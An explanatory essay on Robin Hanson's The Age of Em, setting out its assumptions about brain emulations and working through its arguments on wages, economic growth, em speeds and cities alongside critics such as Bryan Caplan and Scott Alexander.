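# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em as a forecast without a plot

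## The book and the world it describes

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the American economist Robin Hanson, forecasts a society of brain emulations, or *ems*. Each em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain would. Hanson supposes that ems become cheap within a century or so and take over nearly all paid work. He then describes how they would live, much as a social scientist would report on an existing country, covering wages, cities, firms, law, mating, war and swearing.

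Oxford University Press published *The Age of Em*, Hanson's first book, in hardback on 1 June 2016 and released a revised paperback, with 18 per cent more text, two years later. Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at Chicago, then worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* (Wescott, 2016) recounts how he quit at 34, with two small children, to start a doctorate in social science at Caltech. Much of his academic work concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

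The idea is 22 years older than the book. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write an artificial mind from scratch. The six-page essay appeared in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of future technology. He found most of the future hard to foresee, but he thought this change was clearer than the decades leading up to it, because workers who can be copied would upset an economy in much the same way whatever had come before. The essay already contains much of the later book, including the falling wages, the families of copies, and the workers who think little of a copy's ending. Both works also calculate body height by dividing a person's height by how many times faster the copy thinks. An "upload" in the 1994 essay that thinks 260 times faster than a person has a body 7 millimetres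 tall, and an em in the 2016 book that thinks 1,000 times faster has one of 2 millimetres.

The essay lacks breadth. It gives much of its space to politics (whether to ban or tax uploads) and to advice for readers who might live to see them. The book describes the rest of the society. *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a George Mason University grant proposal that Hanson wrote in 2015 with the book in draft, describes how he worked. He used as many simple, standard tools from as many disciplines as he could make relevant, and he kept the analysis mostly qualitative because formal models are slow to build and narrow in scope.

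### What an em is

When Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, asked him for the short version, Hanson compared brain emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer. One way to do that is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. The second way requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In a brain, the cells are the machine, and the person's memories, skills and habits are the program. So an engineer would need to know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how billions of them together produce a sentence or a feeling of resentment.

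Three technologies have to be ready. Scanners must record, in enough spatial and chemical detail, which cells a particular brain contains and how they connect. Researchers must have a working model of every type of cell. And computers must be fast and cheap enough to run all those models together for less than a worker's wage. Hanson judged in 2016 that none was good enough yet but that all probably would be within roughly a century. He draws here on the *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap, a 2008 report by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. If computers are the last to be ready, everyone can see the change approaching and many can take part in it, whereas a late breakthrough in cell models would make it a surprise and give a few people most of the benefit.

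Hanson's *Introduction* (2016) defines a good em by its behaviour: it has nearly the same input and output as the original person, so one could talk with it and persuade it to do a job. He mostly leaves to others the question of whether it would also be conscious. In 1994 he argued only that an upload would have to act as if it had feelings, and that many people would therefore believe it had them. A forecast of wages needs about that much and no more. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that someone would have to convince a new em that it was the emulation, because psychologically it was the original person the day before.

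Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives three reasons why an em's life then diverges from a human's. An em can be copied, it can run at different speeds, and it needs no body.

Copying an em works like copying a file. Both copies remember the same childhood and have the same skills, and they differ only as their experiences diverge. A firm that needs a thousand programmers can train one and copy her. All the copies of one original person form a *clan*. A *spur* is a copy made for a short task, then ended or retired to a much slower speed. A plumber might split into a hundred copies in the morning, each doing a different job, with only one carrying on in the evening.

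An em's speed depends on the hardware that someone will pay for. Hanson thinks that ems could run anywhere from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster, and that cost rises in proportion to speed across this range. The typical working em is a "kilo-em", which runs at about a thousand times human speed. *Calendar time* is time as *biological humans*, people living in ordinary bodies, experience it, and *subjective time* is time as the em experiences it. A kilo-em experiences a thousand subjective days, or about two years and nine months, in one calendar day, and a working life of a subjective century takes about five calendar weeks. Doubling an em's speed doubles its cost per calendar hour but doesn't change its cost per subjective hour.

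Most ems would work and play in virtual reality, where they would never need to eat or wash and would never fall ill. Those who handle physical objects would use robot bodies, with faster ems using smaller ones. Somebody would still have to pay for the computer hardware, energy, cooling and space each em needs, and an em would stop running if nobody did.

### What Hanson assumes

Nearly everything in the book is a *conditional forecast*, a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. The assumption that comes before all the others is that emulation arrives ahead of any other human-level AI. Hanson extrapolated from the progress he had seen in the rest of the field and guessed that it would be less than halfway to human ability when ems appeared, so that for a good while an em would have no cheaper rival. (Trained models have since made this the most doubtful premise in the book.)

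He also assumes that nobody can do much to redesign an em's mind. Its owner can switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, speed it up or slow it down, and apply a limited set of tweaks with limited effects. This follows fairly naturally from the comparison with old software, since people who emulate a brain because they cannot understand it are unlikely to be able to improve it. If ems therefore keep human habits and feelings, research on human workers, couples and voters applies to them. Most of that research would be useless if engineers could rebuild ems at will.

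The remaining large assumption is that markets are competitive, regulation is light, and no government or alliance is strong enough to restrict copying across the world. Hanson told Fitch that this was a simplification of the kind theorists make to get concrete results, and compared it to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He does not recommend these conditions, or even quite predict them. He also assumes that customs nobody can fully explain will continue. For example, he expects ems to swear because people swear now.

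Wherever several possibilities remain, Hanson picks the one that seems most likely or the one that is simplest to reason from. He calls the result a *baseline* scenario. It is a detailed, self-consistent account of one future, meant as the centre of a group of similar futures, though he expects the real future to be stranger.

### The em world

Many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a handful of very dense cities. Computer hardware fills about half the volume of such a city, and pipes for cooling and transport fill most of the rest. The cities draw in rivers of iced water, and hot air rises from their towers into tall clouds. Ems live close together because signals take time to travel. Light needs a ten-thousandth of a second to cover 15 kilometres and return. To a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, that feels like a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction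 time. Ems who are further apart than this notice a lag when they talk. Travel to other planets would take so long in subjective time that hardly any em would consider it. In virtual reality, ems see the same cities with sunlit spires and broad green boulevards.

Almost all these ems descend from about a thousand people (in interviews Hanson sometimes says a few hundred). Employers want the best worker for each job and can have as many copies of that worker as they like, so most of humanity leaves no em descendants who matter to the economy. The successful clans consist of people who love their work and who, Hanson thinks, are as able and driven as Olympic medallists and heads of state. Copying also makes labour so plentiful that pay falls close to a *subsistence wage*, which only just covers the cost of staying alive. For an em, that cost is mainly hardware, energy and cooling. Ems work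 at least half their waking hours. They do not go hungry, and most remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for.

At any moment most ems are spurs, or short-lived copies. In Hanson's account, an em facing the end of a spur asks whether it wants to remember the afternoon, and does not think of the end as death. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the review in Reason, disputes this, since each spur is a fully aware copy of a human mind and might well object. Hanson's ems do dread mind theft, because a thief who has a copy can enslave or torture it. Clans do much of what families and companies do now. They pool money, answer in law for their members' conduct and negotiate with employers, and they can advise a member from the recorded experience of millions who were nearly the same person. Bosses run faster than their staff, and speed is a sign of rank. After a subjective century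 or so of work, a mind becomes too set in its ways to compete and retires to a slow speed, which costs little.

Biological humans live far from the cities. They cannot compete with ems for wages, so they live on what they own. Their investments grow with the enormous growth of the em economy, even as their share of the total shrinks, and Hanson expects most of them to be comfortable. Someone who owned nothing but the ability to work would have no such income, so he told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that people should secure assets or insurance before the change comes. The *em era*, the period in which ems do most of the world's work, lasts a year or two by the calendar.

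### A passage, and a story for comparison

Most of the book consists of small inferences. Slate Star Codex quotes a typical one, which starts from research on present-day workers. Mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores about 1 per cent a minute, so six minutes' rest makes up for the 6 per cent lost in an hour's work. People need roughly a tenth of the working day for breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Hanson concludes that employers will design many em tasks to take about an hour and that "many spurs are likely to last for about this duration". He then moves on to another topic without telling the story of any particular spur.

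In the same review, Alexander uses this material to make up a story with a hero, an obstacle and a resolution, so the reader wants to know how it ends. One of the millions of copies of Elon Musk falls for a copy of Taylor Swift who sings in a nightclub. He looks up how often Swifts say yes to Musks (87.35 per cent of the time), and the two begin dating. Then his employer moves him to a job that runs at 10,000 times human speed. Her nightclub runs at 100 times and will not pay for her to go faster, so a three-hour evening for her lasts twelve and a half days for him. They solve the problem when she lets him run a fast copy of her whenever he is lonely.

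Hanson covers couples who run at different speeds in a sentence or two. He suggests that if employers want more of one sex than the other, the sex in less demand may run slowly and speed up from time to time to meet its partners. This claim is about millions of couples and doesn't depend on any particular pair, such as Alexander's. Hanson told Klein that his book has "no characters or plot". He left them out deliberately because he wants to know what is usual in the em world, and stories usually follow exceptions.

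A description of what is usual has to stay true for a while, which it can do if the society is in a *steady state*. In economics, this means that the main relations of a society stay constant, even if its size grows. Hanson expects population, tools and output to stay nearly constant too, but only in the very distant future, once there is almost nothing useful left to invent. The em economy has a *doubling time* of about a month, so after a year its output is some 4,000 times larger. But the number of ems has grown along with it, so pay per em is still near the cost of hardware, and most workers are still spurs from the same few clans. The nearest precedent is the farming era. By the figures in the *Introduction*, the world's farming population doubled about once every thousand years, while incomes stayed close to subsistence.

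Subjective time makes the em world even calmer for those who live in it. A month is 83 years to a kilo-em, so an economy that seems to explode to a biological human doubles about once in an em's career. Ours doubles roughly every 15 years. Hanson acknowledges that the em world is only approximately steady, since he expects computing to keep getting cheaper and typical em speeds to rise at first and later fall. He also leaves the transition to that world mostly out of the baseline. An emulation is worth very little until it is finished and a great deal afterward, so the transition would be abrupt and hard to forecast. His description begins once the new order has settled and ends a year or two later by the calendar, when something else replaces the ems, though he does not claim to know what.

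## How the em economy is worked out

Hanson works out most features of the em world by combining something an em can do with an ordinary finding about how people or markets behave, rather than deriving them all from one big model. His results about pay, growth, speed and cities support most of the others. Some of these four are much better supported than others, and the later ones use numbers from the earlier ones, so a weak estimate can affect many later results.

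### Wages

In 1994 Hanson made his case about pay with the example of a contract lawyer. She is already an upload, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. Suppose she doesn't mind either way whether more people like her exist. Suppose too that she keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, so that the copy starts with nothing. Hanson thinks she would plausibly agree as long as she expected the copy to find its life worth living, much as a parent might reason about having a child. That takes a certain minimum income. The copy can even start out in debt for its own brain and body, provided its wages cover the repayments. So she says yes whenever

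w − d ≥ m

where *w* is the copy's yearly wage, *d* is its yearly debt repayment, and *m* is the lowest yearly income on which she would think the copy's life worth having.

In an invented example, contract lawyers earn 90,000 a year, repayments come to 10,000, and a lawyer called Ann could be content on 20,000. A copy of Ann has 80,000 left after repayments, four times what she needs. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage slightly, but Ann keeps agreeing to be copied until the wage reaches 30,000. Beth, who is just as good a lawyer, wants 60,000 after repayments, so she stops agreeing once the wage drops below 70,000. Her refusal doesn't hold the wage up, because copies of Ann take the work she turns down. By the end there are more contract lawyers than before, nearly all of them Ann or her copies, and Beth and the biological lawyers have had to find something else to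 do.

One Ann might not be enough. If she were the only lawyer willing to work for so little, she could limit her own copies and keep the wage just under 70,000, where Beth still wouldn't compete. Hanson addresses this in a footnote, saying there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He also expected some families of copies to restrict their numbers, much as software firms charge more than the cost of an extra copy to earn back their initial spending.

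Wages fall a little later in trades where no upload has any training. If the wage exceeds an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning the job, someone will lend the money for a copy to learn it. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Uploads would also have to learn most jobs by watching colleagues who still work at human speed. These obstacles slow the fall in wages but don't stop it. Hanson admits a more lasting obstacle in creative trades, where many copies of the same upload may think too much alike.

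Ann's minimum could still be far above subsistence, and Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for bare survival. He argues that selection would bring the minimum down. Whoever accepts a little less gets more of the jobs, so most of the next round of copies are made from that person. Lenders speed this up by looking for able people with modest demands, who are the most likely to repay. After enough rounds, *m* is the minimum of the few originals with the most extreme values. From this point the argument depends on who those originals are, which is a separate dispute. Hanson does not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because they compete on pay for a given amount of work. A fast lawyer can therefore win work from one who charges less, and spending that keeps a worker productive continues.

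Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar result in 2001 without assuming anything about what the workers want. In that model investors can buy computers for ordinary computing or for running machine workers. If one use paid better, they would move their money into it until the returns matched. A machine worker's wage therefore settles at the cost of owning its computer for a year:

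wage = (i + p) × P

Here *P* is the price of the computer, *i* is the interest rate and *p* is the rate at which computer prices are falling. Suppose the computer costs 10,000 and interest is 5 per cent (both figures are invented). Suppose also that prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's worked example, a fall of about 35 per cent a year. The wage is then 40 per cent of 10,000, or 4,000, and two years later it is 2,000. A human doing the same work earns no more than that, even if it isn't enough for a human to live on. The exception is work that customers will pay extra to have a human do. If there is enough of it, human wages can keep rising with the economy.

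By the time firms have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and have about 1,000 useful mind tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. That is a wide range. McCluskey, who reviewed the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, asked whether pay would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50. At 50 per cent, an em could spend a third of its income freely, while at 1 per cent it could spend almost none. McCluskey added that one could just as well call ems rich people with high living costs.

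In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes wanted redistribution, and regulation to slow the transition to ems. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of making an upload only if somebody prevented the vast majority of uploads from existing. That seems right, given how cheap copying would be. A minimum wage for ems would limit their number, and it would have to apply everywhere.

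Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason and one of the book's harshest reviewers, doesn't dispute this part. In *What the Future Holds*, an earlier post on the blog Bet On It, he almost completely agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages, while humans would continue to consume well above subsistence. The wage argument is the strongest in the book. It depends on cheap copying, competition and a few willing people, and it would apply to any worker an employer can copy.

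### Growth

Growth is held back because skilled adults can't be produced as quickly as machines, and more machines are of limited use without more people to work them. Hanson (2012) writes in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500. Ems remove this limit because a factory can make the hardware and a copy of a trained worker can run on it at once. The economy can then grow about as fast as factories can build more factories.

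The speed of ems has little to do with how fast their economy grows, and Hanson lists the opposite view among common myths about growth. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a given stock of computers does roughly the same amount of work whether it runs a few fast ems or many slow ones.

Hanson's first estimate, which Alexander quotes in the Slate Star Codex review, is that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also mentions designs from two or three decades earlier for systems that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months.

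The next estimate, which Caplan quotes on Econlib, uses 3D printers. Some can print about half of their own parts in three days of constant use. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in six days. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need 33 days. Neither figure includes the time to build the mine, power station or chip plant that supplies the printer.

The remaining estimate comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He treats the record as a series of *modes*, or periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In the version he prefers (revised in 2000), output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth was thus about 250 times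 faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. He adds a ratio of about 150 between hunting and the earlier growth of animal brains. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. In the book, he widens this range to between a week and a month.

The narrow range depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's preferred formula lets each mode blend into the next at its own rate. He also tried adding the modes together, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7) but needed an extra mode between farming and industry. With that extra mode, the last two speed-ups are much smaller, so the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he gave a range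 of one month to four years. In his 2001 paper, he cites the same work for a median forecast of one to two years.

The data are also thin. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to look at economic output over such a long period, but there are only 54 data points, and for most of the period the output figure is a guess at population multiplied by a roughly constant standard of living. One of the three ratios involves brain size, which he admits is not obviously a measure of an economy. He inferred the 6.3-year doubling time for a transition still under way, while actual world output was doubling about every 15 years.

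The record could equally reflect one continuous acceleration rather than separate modes, as Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. Hanson tested the simplest curve of that kind. It fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and it implied that world output would become infinite in 2004. But his own curves have more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier to get. Hanson calls the historical method a weak clue, which is fair.

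From these estimates Hanson chose a doubling time of one month to use in the rest of the book. His own formal model gives something much slower. The 2001 paper starts from the standard textbook account of growth, in which steady growth comes to

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* is the growth of the human population and *p* is again the rate at which computer prices fall. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (*α*), on ordinary capital such as factories (*β*) and on computers (*γ*).

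Hanson picks values he considers conservative: *a* is 1 per cent, *h* is 1.5 per cent, *p* is about 35 per cent, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The top of the fraction is then about 2.07 per cent and the bottom is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years, much as it did when he wrote. If machines do the workers' jobs, the 0.25 moves from human labour, which grows slowly, to computers, which get cheaper fast. With *α* at 0 and *γ* at 0.27, the fraction becomes 10.4 per cent over 0.23, so the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months.

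Small changes in the model's parameters change this result a lot. If output depends a fifth more on each input, the doubling time falls below six months. If some jobs stay with humans, so that *α* drops only to 0.05, it rises to 27 months. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience instead of with time. In that version, cutting *α* from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model's assumptions about technology are conservative, but those about construction are optimistic, since new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out. The model makes a good case that copyable workers would raise growth a great deal, but it doesn't establish a precise doubling time.

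Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In his Econlib review he objects that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that zoning alone could stop such rapid growth. Even the most permissive places, where an em economy would presumably start, have plenty of regulation, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations would run short. And if ems were bad at even one crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

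Caplan also objects to how Hanson handles probability. He argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so one should give this one a probability close to zero before looking at the evidence. A story about 3D printers and a pattern drawn from a few past eras are too weak to raise that probability much. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the present growth rate.

Hanson replies, in a passage Caplan quotes in a follow-up post on Econlib, that one could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people overcame them. The em economy may start late for similar reasons, and the book is mainly about what happens after it starts. He doubts that the obstacles could last forever, because overcoming them might let one city or nation dominate the world. He suspects that Caplan's near-zero prior is only intuition, and that Caplan would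 have been just as dismissive of space flight in 1900.

Caplan was not persuaded, and answered that an economy has to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks to keep doubling every month, because bigger and faster changes meet more of them. He could accept a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century. But even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

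Hanson's precedents count against the idea that bottlenecks rule out any jump in growth, but they don't show how big the next jump would be, which is what Caplan disputed. Hanson came close to granting this in 2012, when a questioner asked whether such growth might tear society apart. He said that a society's ability to handle change limits how fast it can grow, and that he would have to predict a slower rate if ems found no way to adapt quickly. On that reading, a doubling time of a month is roughly what the factories would allow if nothing else limited growth.

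Later research supports neither man's number. *The Industrial Explosion*, a study of how fast automated industry could expand, estimates that with present physical technology and abundant machine intelligence, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought, which published the study, attributes the lag partly to the time it takes to build complex factories from scratch. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, finds most objections unlikely to be decisive and considers such growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour. The usual threshold for such growth is 30 per cent a year, many times what Caplan would find amazing. But the review also finds high confidence unwarranted, and its open questions include regulation and physical bottlenecks,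 both of which Caplan raised. On this evidence, a doubling time of about a year looks defensible, but a month is a bold guess.

The wage argument still holds if factories can't build hardware quickly. Ems would earn little more than the rent on their hardware, but that rent would stay high because hardware would stay scarce, so biological humans could compete with them for longer.

One of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, asked what this growing output would consist of and who would want it. Hanson replied in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what it needs to subsist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

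### Speed and work

Because a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, employers can choose the speed that suits each job. In one example, a firm of 341 people has a single chief, and each boss manages four people. The top three layers contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 people, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. Hanson replaces them with one em running 21 times faster. The hardware costs about the same, but the new boss has far fewer meetings to attend, and subordinates speed up briefly when they need to talk to it. He concludes that bosses will be fast and firms will be larger. He takes for granted that one em can do the work of 21 people who may have been good at different things.

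The same reasoning applies to time off. An em that takes a full day off at 720 times its working speed is away for only two minutes of its colleagues' time, at no extra cost. Hanson therefore expects ems to run faster during leisure than at work.

Rest breaks give a first idea of what a spur, a short-lived copy of an em, can save. If a worker rests six minutes for each hour of work, breaks take up one minute in eleven of the working day. If a fresh spur works the hour and then ends, its performance falls from 100 per cent to 94, averaging 97, and nobody pays for the six minutes of rest. We don't know whether a worker who knows she has only an hour left would tire at the ordinary rate.

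Skipping breaks saves only about 9 per cent, however, while Hanson says spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest must come mainly from skipping sleep and leisure. An em that works 12 hours of each subjective day also needs hardware for the other 12, while a spur that starts rested needs it only while it works, which alone accounts for a factor of two. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves that state, runs a copy until it tires, and then starts another from the same saved state, for as long as there are patients.

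The resulting memories can be very misleading. In Hanson's 2012 talk, the plumber who splits into copies every morning remembers working only two hours a day, so he would sincerely describe his life as leisurely. But if 1,000 copies each do a two-hour job and one of them goes on to enjoy the rest of the day, they spend 2,000 hours on plumbing and 22 on everything else, so plumbing takes up 99 per cent of their combined time.

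Spurs are cheap, but firms would still keep some workers longer because spurs learn nothing that lasts. When a reader suggested switching a chef on for a single recipe and then off again, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. He judges that most em tasks leave nothing worth remembering and so suit spurs, but he offers much less support for that judgement than for the arithmetic.

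Physical travel is unattractive to fast ems because it feels so slow. A one-hour hypersonic flight between New York and Los Angeles would feel like 1,000 hours, or nearly 42 days, to a kilo-em. An em can avoid the trip by sending itself as data, but goods have to be moved physically, so Hanson expects ems to make most things close to where they use them. Alexander notes that fast economic growth adds to the problem, because a cargo could lose most of its value on the way.

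Running slowly, on the other hand, makes retirement cheap. In Alexander's worked example in the Slate Star Codex review, a year at human speed costs 100 dollars and an em has saved only 10. At a thousandth of human speed it needs 10 cents a year, which is what 10 dollars earns at 1 per cent interest. The em can go on indefinitely, although one subjective week takes about 19 calendar years. In general, the speed an em can afford, as a fraction of human speed, is

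(savings × rate of return) / yearly cost at human speed

However, interest of 1 per cent doesn't fit Hanson's scenario. If investments grow as fast as an economy that doubles every month, as he supposes for human investors, the yearly return is around 830 per cent. The same 10 dollars then pays for about 83 dollars' worth of computing a year, enough to run at more than four-fifths of human speed. A kilo-em would still have to slow down about 1,200 times to reach that speed. So an em that had saved a tenth of the cost of one subjective year could retire to roughly the pace of a biological human. If the economy doubled once a year instead, the em would have to run about twelve times slower.

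A slow retiree has little control over what happens next. The slower the retiree runs relative to the world, the less subjective time passes before the next war or collapse. Hanson accepts that this instability limits how long slow retirees can expect to live. Alexander expects someone to bomb the data centre after a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes.

### Cities

Hanson's argument about cities starts from two familiar findings. Cities exist because people and firms gain from being near one another, and congestion limits their growth because everyone who wants to meet has to travel through the same crowded streets. Ems can meet in virtual reality by sending signals, without moving their brains. Hanson infers that ems keep the gains from closeness and escape most of the congestion, so their cities grow much larger than ours. Human cities today are spread fairly evenly across all sizes,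 from small towns to giants, but he expects most ems to live in a few giant cities.

Signal delay limits how far apart ems can be and still meet without noticing a lag. The limit is 15 kilometres for kilo-ems, and it varies inversely with an em's speed.

| Speed compared with a human | Farthest distance for a meeting without lag | How long a one-hour flight feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 hour |
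| 16 times | about 1,000 km | 16 hours |
| 256 times | about 60 km | 11 days |
| 1,000 times | 15 km | 42 days |
| 16 million times | about 1 metre | 1,800 years |

Fast ems therefore pay for central sites, with slower ones in rings around them, though the very fastest often end up at the edge. An em at human speed could hold meetings across most of the Earth and would have little reason to live in a city to be near others. Ems crowd together because they are fast, and Hanson's estimate of their typical speed depends on his estimate of economic growth. He thinks the jobs of ems slower than kilo-ems would change before their careers ended, which makes sense if the economy doubles every month, or every 83 subjective years for a kilo-em. If it doubled once a year, an em at only 83 times human speed would have the same 83 years between doublings, and it could meet others up to 180 kilometres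 away. Other pressures, such as the advantage of a quick boss, might still favour fast ems, but the 15-kilometre city depends partly on the monthly doubling.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a generally admiring review, Baum (2017) objects to the evidence for the first step, the claim that the economic benefits of clustering would continue in an em world. Hanson cites a popular article about Amazon's data centres. Baum says the data centres are certainly large, and em cities may well be large for similar reasons, but the size of the data centres doesn't show that em cities would be large.

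The objection is a good one, because a company may find it cheaper to house computers together even if the programs on them gain nothing from it. Hanson needs evidence that workers who meet only in virtual reality still benefit from being closer together once they are close enough not to notice a lag. The congestion argument doesn't provide it, since it explains only why em cities could grow so large, not why ems would want to live in them. Signal delay gives fast ems a reason to stay within range of the people they work with, but that would justify many clusters, each about as big as its members' work requires. For a handful of cities to hold nearly everyone, the gains from closeness would have to keep increasing with city size, and an article about Amazon's buildings isn't evidence that they do.

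## Hanson's case for describing an era instead of telling a story

Hanson also has a historical reason to expect giant cities. Forager bands held roughly 20 to 50 people and farming villages 500 to 2,000, while industrial cities hold 100,000 to 10 million. Community size has roughly squared from each era to the next, and squaring a million gives a trillion for the next era. In the *Introduction* Hanson calls predictions like this "clearly fantastic" and admits that they come from a few poorly understood data points. He still counts the pattern as a clue, and it supports the same conclusion as his argument about congestion.

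### The procedure

Hanson builds most of the book by combining many clues like these. Anders Sandberg quotes Hanson's account of the method in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. (Sandberg co-wrote the emulation roadmap that the book draws on, and he expects the book to become a classic.) Hanson fixes a set of defining assumptions, collects many separate arguments about what tends to go along with them, and combines the results into one consistent account, taking the simplest option where none is clearly the most likely. If nothing in the scenario gives him a reason to expect a change, he assumes that things go on as they have before, or as mainstream theory implies.

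Hanson's forecast of em values, for example, builds on his earlier conclusion that their pay falls close to subsistence. Surveys find that people in poor countries put more weight on conformity, religion, hard work and authority, while people in rich countries care more about self-direction, tolerance and leisure. Subsistence farmers had values like those of poor countries, and foragers had values more like those of rich ones. As industry made people richer, their values drifted from those of farmers towards those of foragers. Hanson infers that farming societies needed strong social pressure to keep people in line, and that wealth has weakened it. If ems are poor again, the pressure should return, so he expects them to be more religious and hierarchical than we are. However, he expects their attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers.

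Hanson told Fitch that this reading of history was questionable but plausible enough. Sandberg also has doubts about the generalisations on farmers and foragers, and expects experts to dispute many points that the book presents as uncontroversial.

Programmers today often save their own time by writing code that wastes computer time. Hanson expects em programmers to prioritise performance again, because each costs little more than the hardware she runs on. He does not choose among the many legal systems that could decide who may create an em, and assumes only that people usually create ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware.

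Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several such details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject most of them and still accept the rest of the book. This is true of the details about software and swearing, but less true of those about growth, speed and cities, where each estimate depends on the one before it.

Hanson relies on theory because nobody has data on the future. In *My Questions For Bryan*, a blog post from June 2016, he writes that "theory drawn from prior data is all we have to go on". He compares his work to economic history. A historian describing a whole society has some documents and artefacts and uses theory to fill the gaps between them. Hanson says he does much the same with fewer fixed points, and his assumptions take the place of the documents. The comparison is fair about the gap-filling, but Hanson chose his assumptions partly because they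 make the analysis easier, and historians can't choose what the archive contains.

More than 150 people commented on drafts, and Hanson lists their complaints in the book's last chapter, *Finale*. The most common was "who cares?" Many readers couldn't see why they should want to know so much about people who were not their children or grandchildren. A few were offended because forecasting society seemed to deny that people can choose their future. Others doubted that anyone can foresee a technology's social effects decades ahead, a more serious objection that needs separate treatment.

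Musgrave (2017), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, answers the first complaint by pointing out that the right amount of effort to spend on the future is surely more than zero. Governments already pay for forecasts of the near future, such as the Global Trends reports by the US intelligence agencies. Hanson told Horgan that people could deal with not knowing which technology will come by defining many scenarios, applying standard theory to each, and setting up betting markets on which technologies are likely to arrive when. *The Age of Em* would then be one study among many, but few others have joined in. Wescott quotes the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, who says that forecasting with social science in this way is very different from what everybody else does.

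### Stories and detail

Many readers of the drafts asked Hanson to turn the material into a novel. He told Fitch that he keeps a long computer file of plot ideas and characters but lacks the skill to use them. He likes science fiction, though mainly for the settings. He says many novels spend the first third on the setting and the rest on a long chase scene, and a reader could stop when the chase begins.

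Hanson also objects to fiction as a way of forecasting. Writers choose details to entertain, so the details often make little sense to people who know the subject. Historical novels show our ancestors as more modern than they were, and he thinks science fiction makes the same mistake about our descendants. He worries too that vivid detail persuades people unfairly. Readers who are attached to a story find its assumptions about wages or robots more believable, even if nothing in the plot is evidence for them.

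Alexander's romance between Musk and Swift shows how a plot can distort a forecast. The couple's problem begins when an employer moves one worker to a much faster job and leaves his partner behind. Hanson expects firms in the larger labour markets to copy and retire whole teams together, and he expects team members to socialise mostly with each other, so a lone transfer like this might be rare. The plot depends on one anyway, because a couple who stayed at the same speed would have no problem to solve.

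Hanson's other argument for dense, plain description comes from *construal-level theory*, a psychological theory that people tend to picture things more abstractly the further away they are in time, space or social distance. Hanson calls the abstract style *far* thinking and the concrete style *near* thinking. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Near/far thinking*, far thinking goes with confident predictions and "polarized evaluations". Hanson adds that people in this mode lean on moral principle and more readily believe things that sound nice. In near mode they pay more attention to practical constraints and expect their theories to have exceptions. He thinks near habits are better for forecasting, but people slip into far mode when they think about the future because they have few concrete details to work with.

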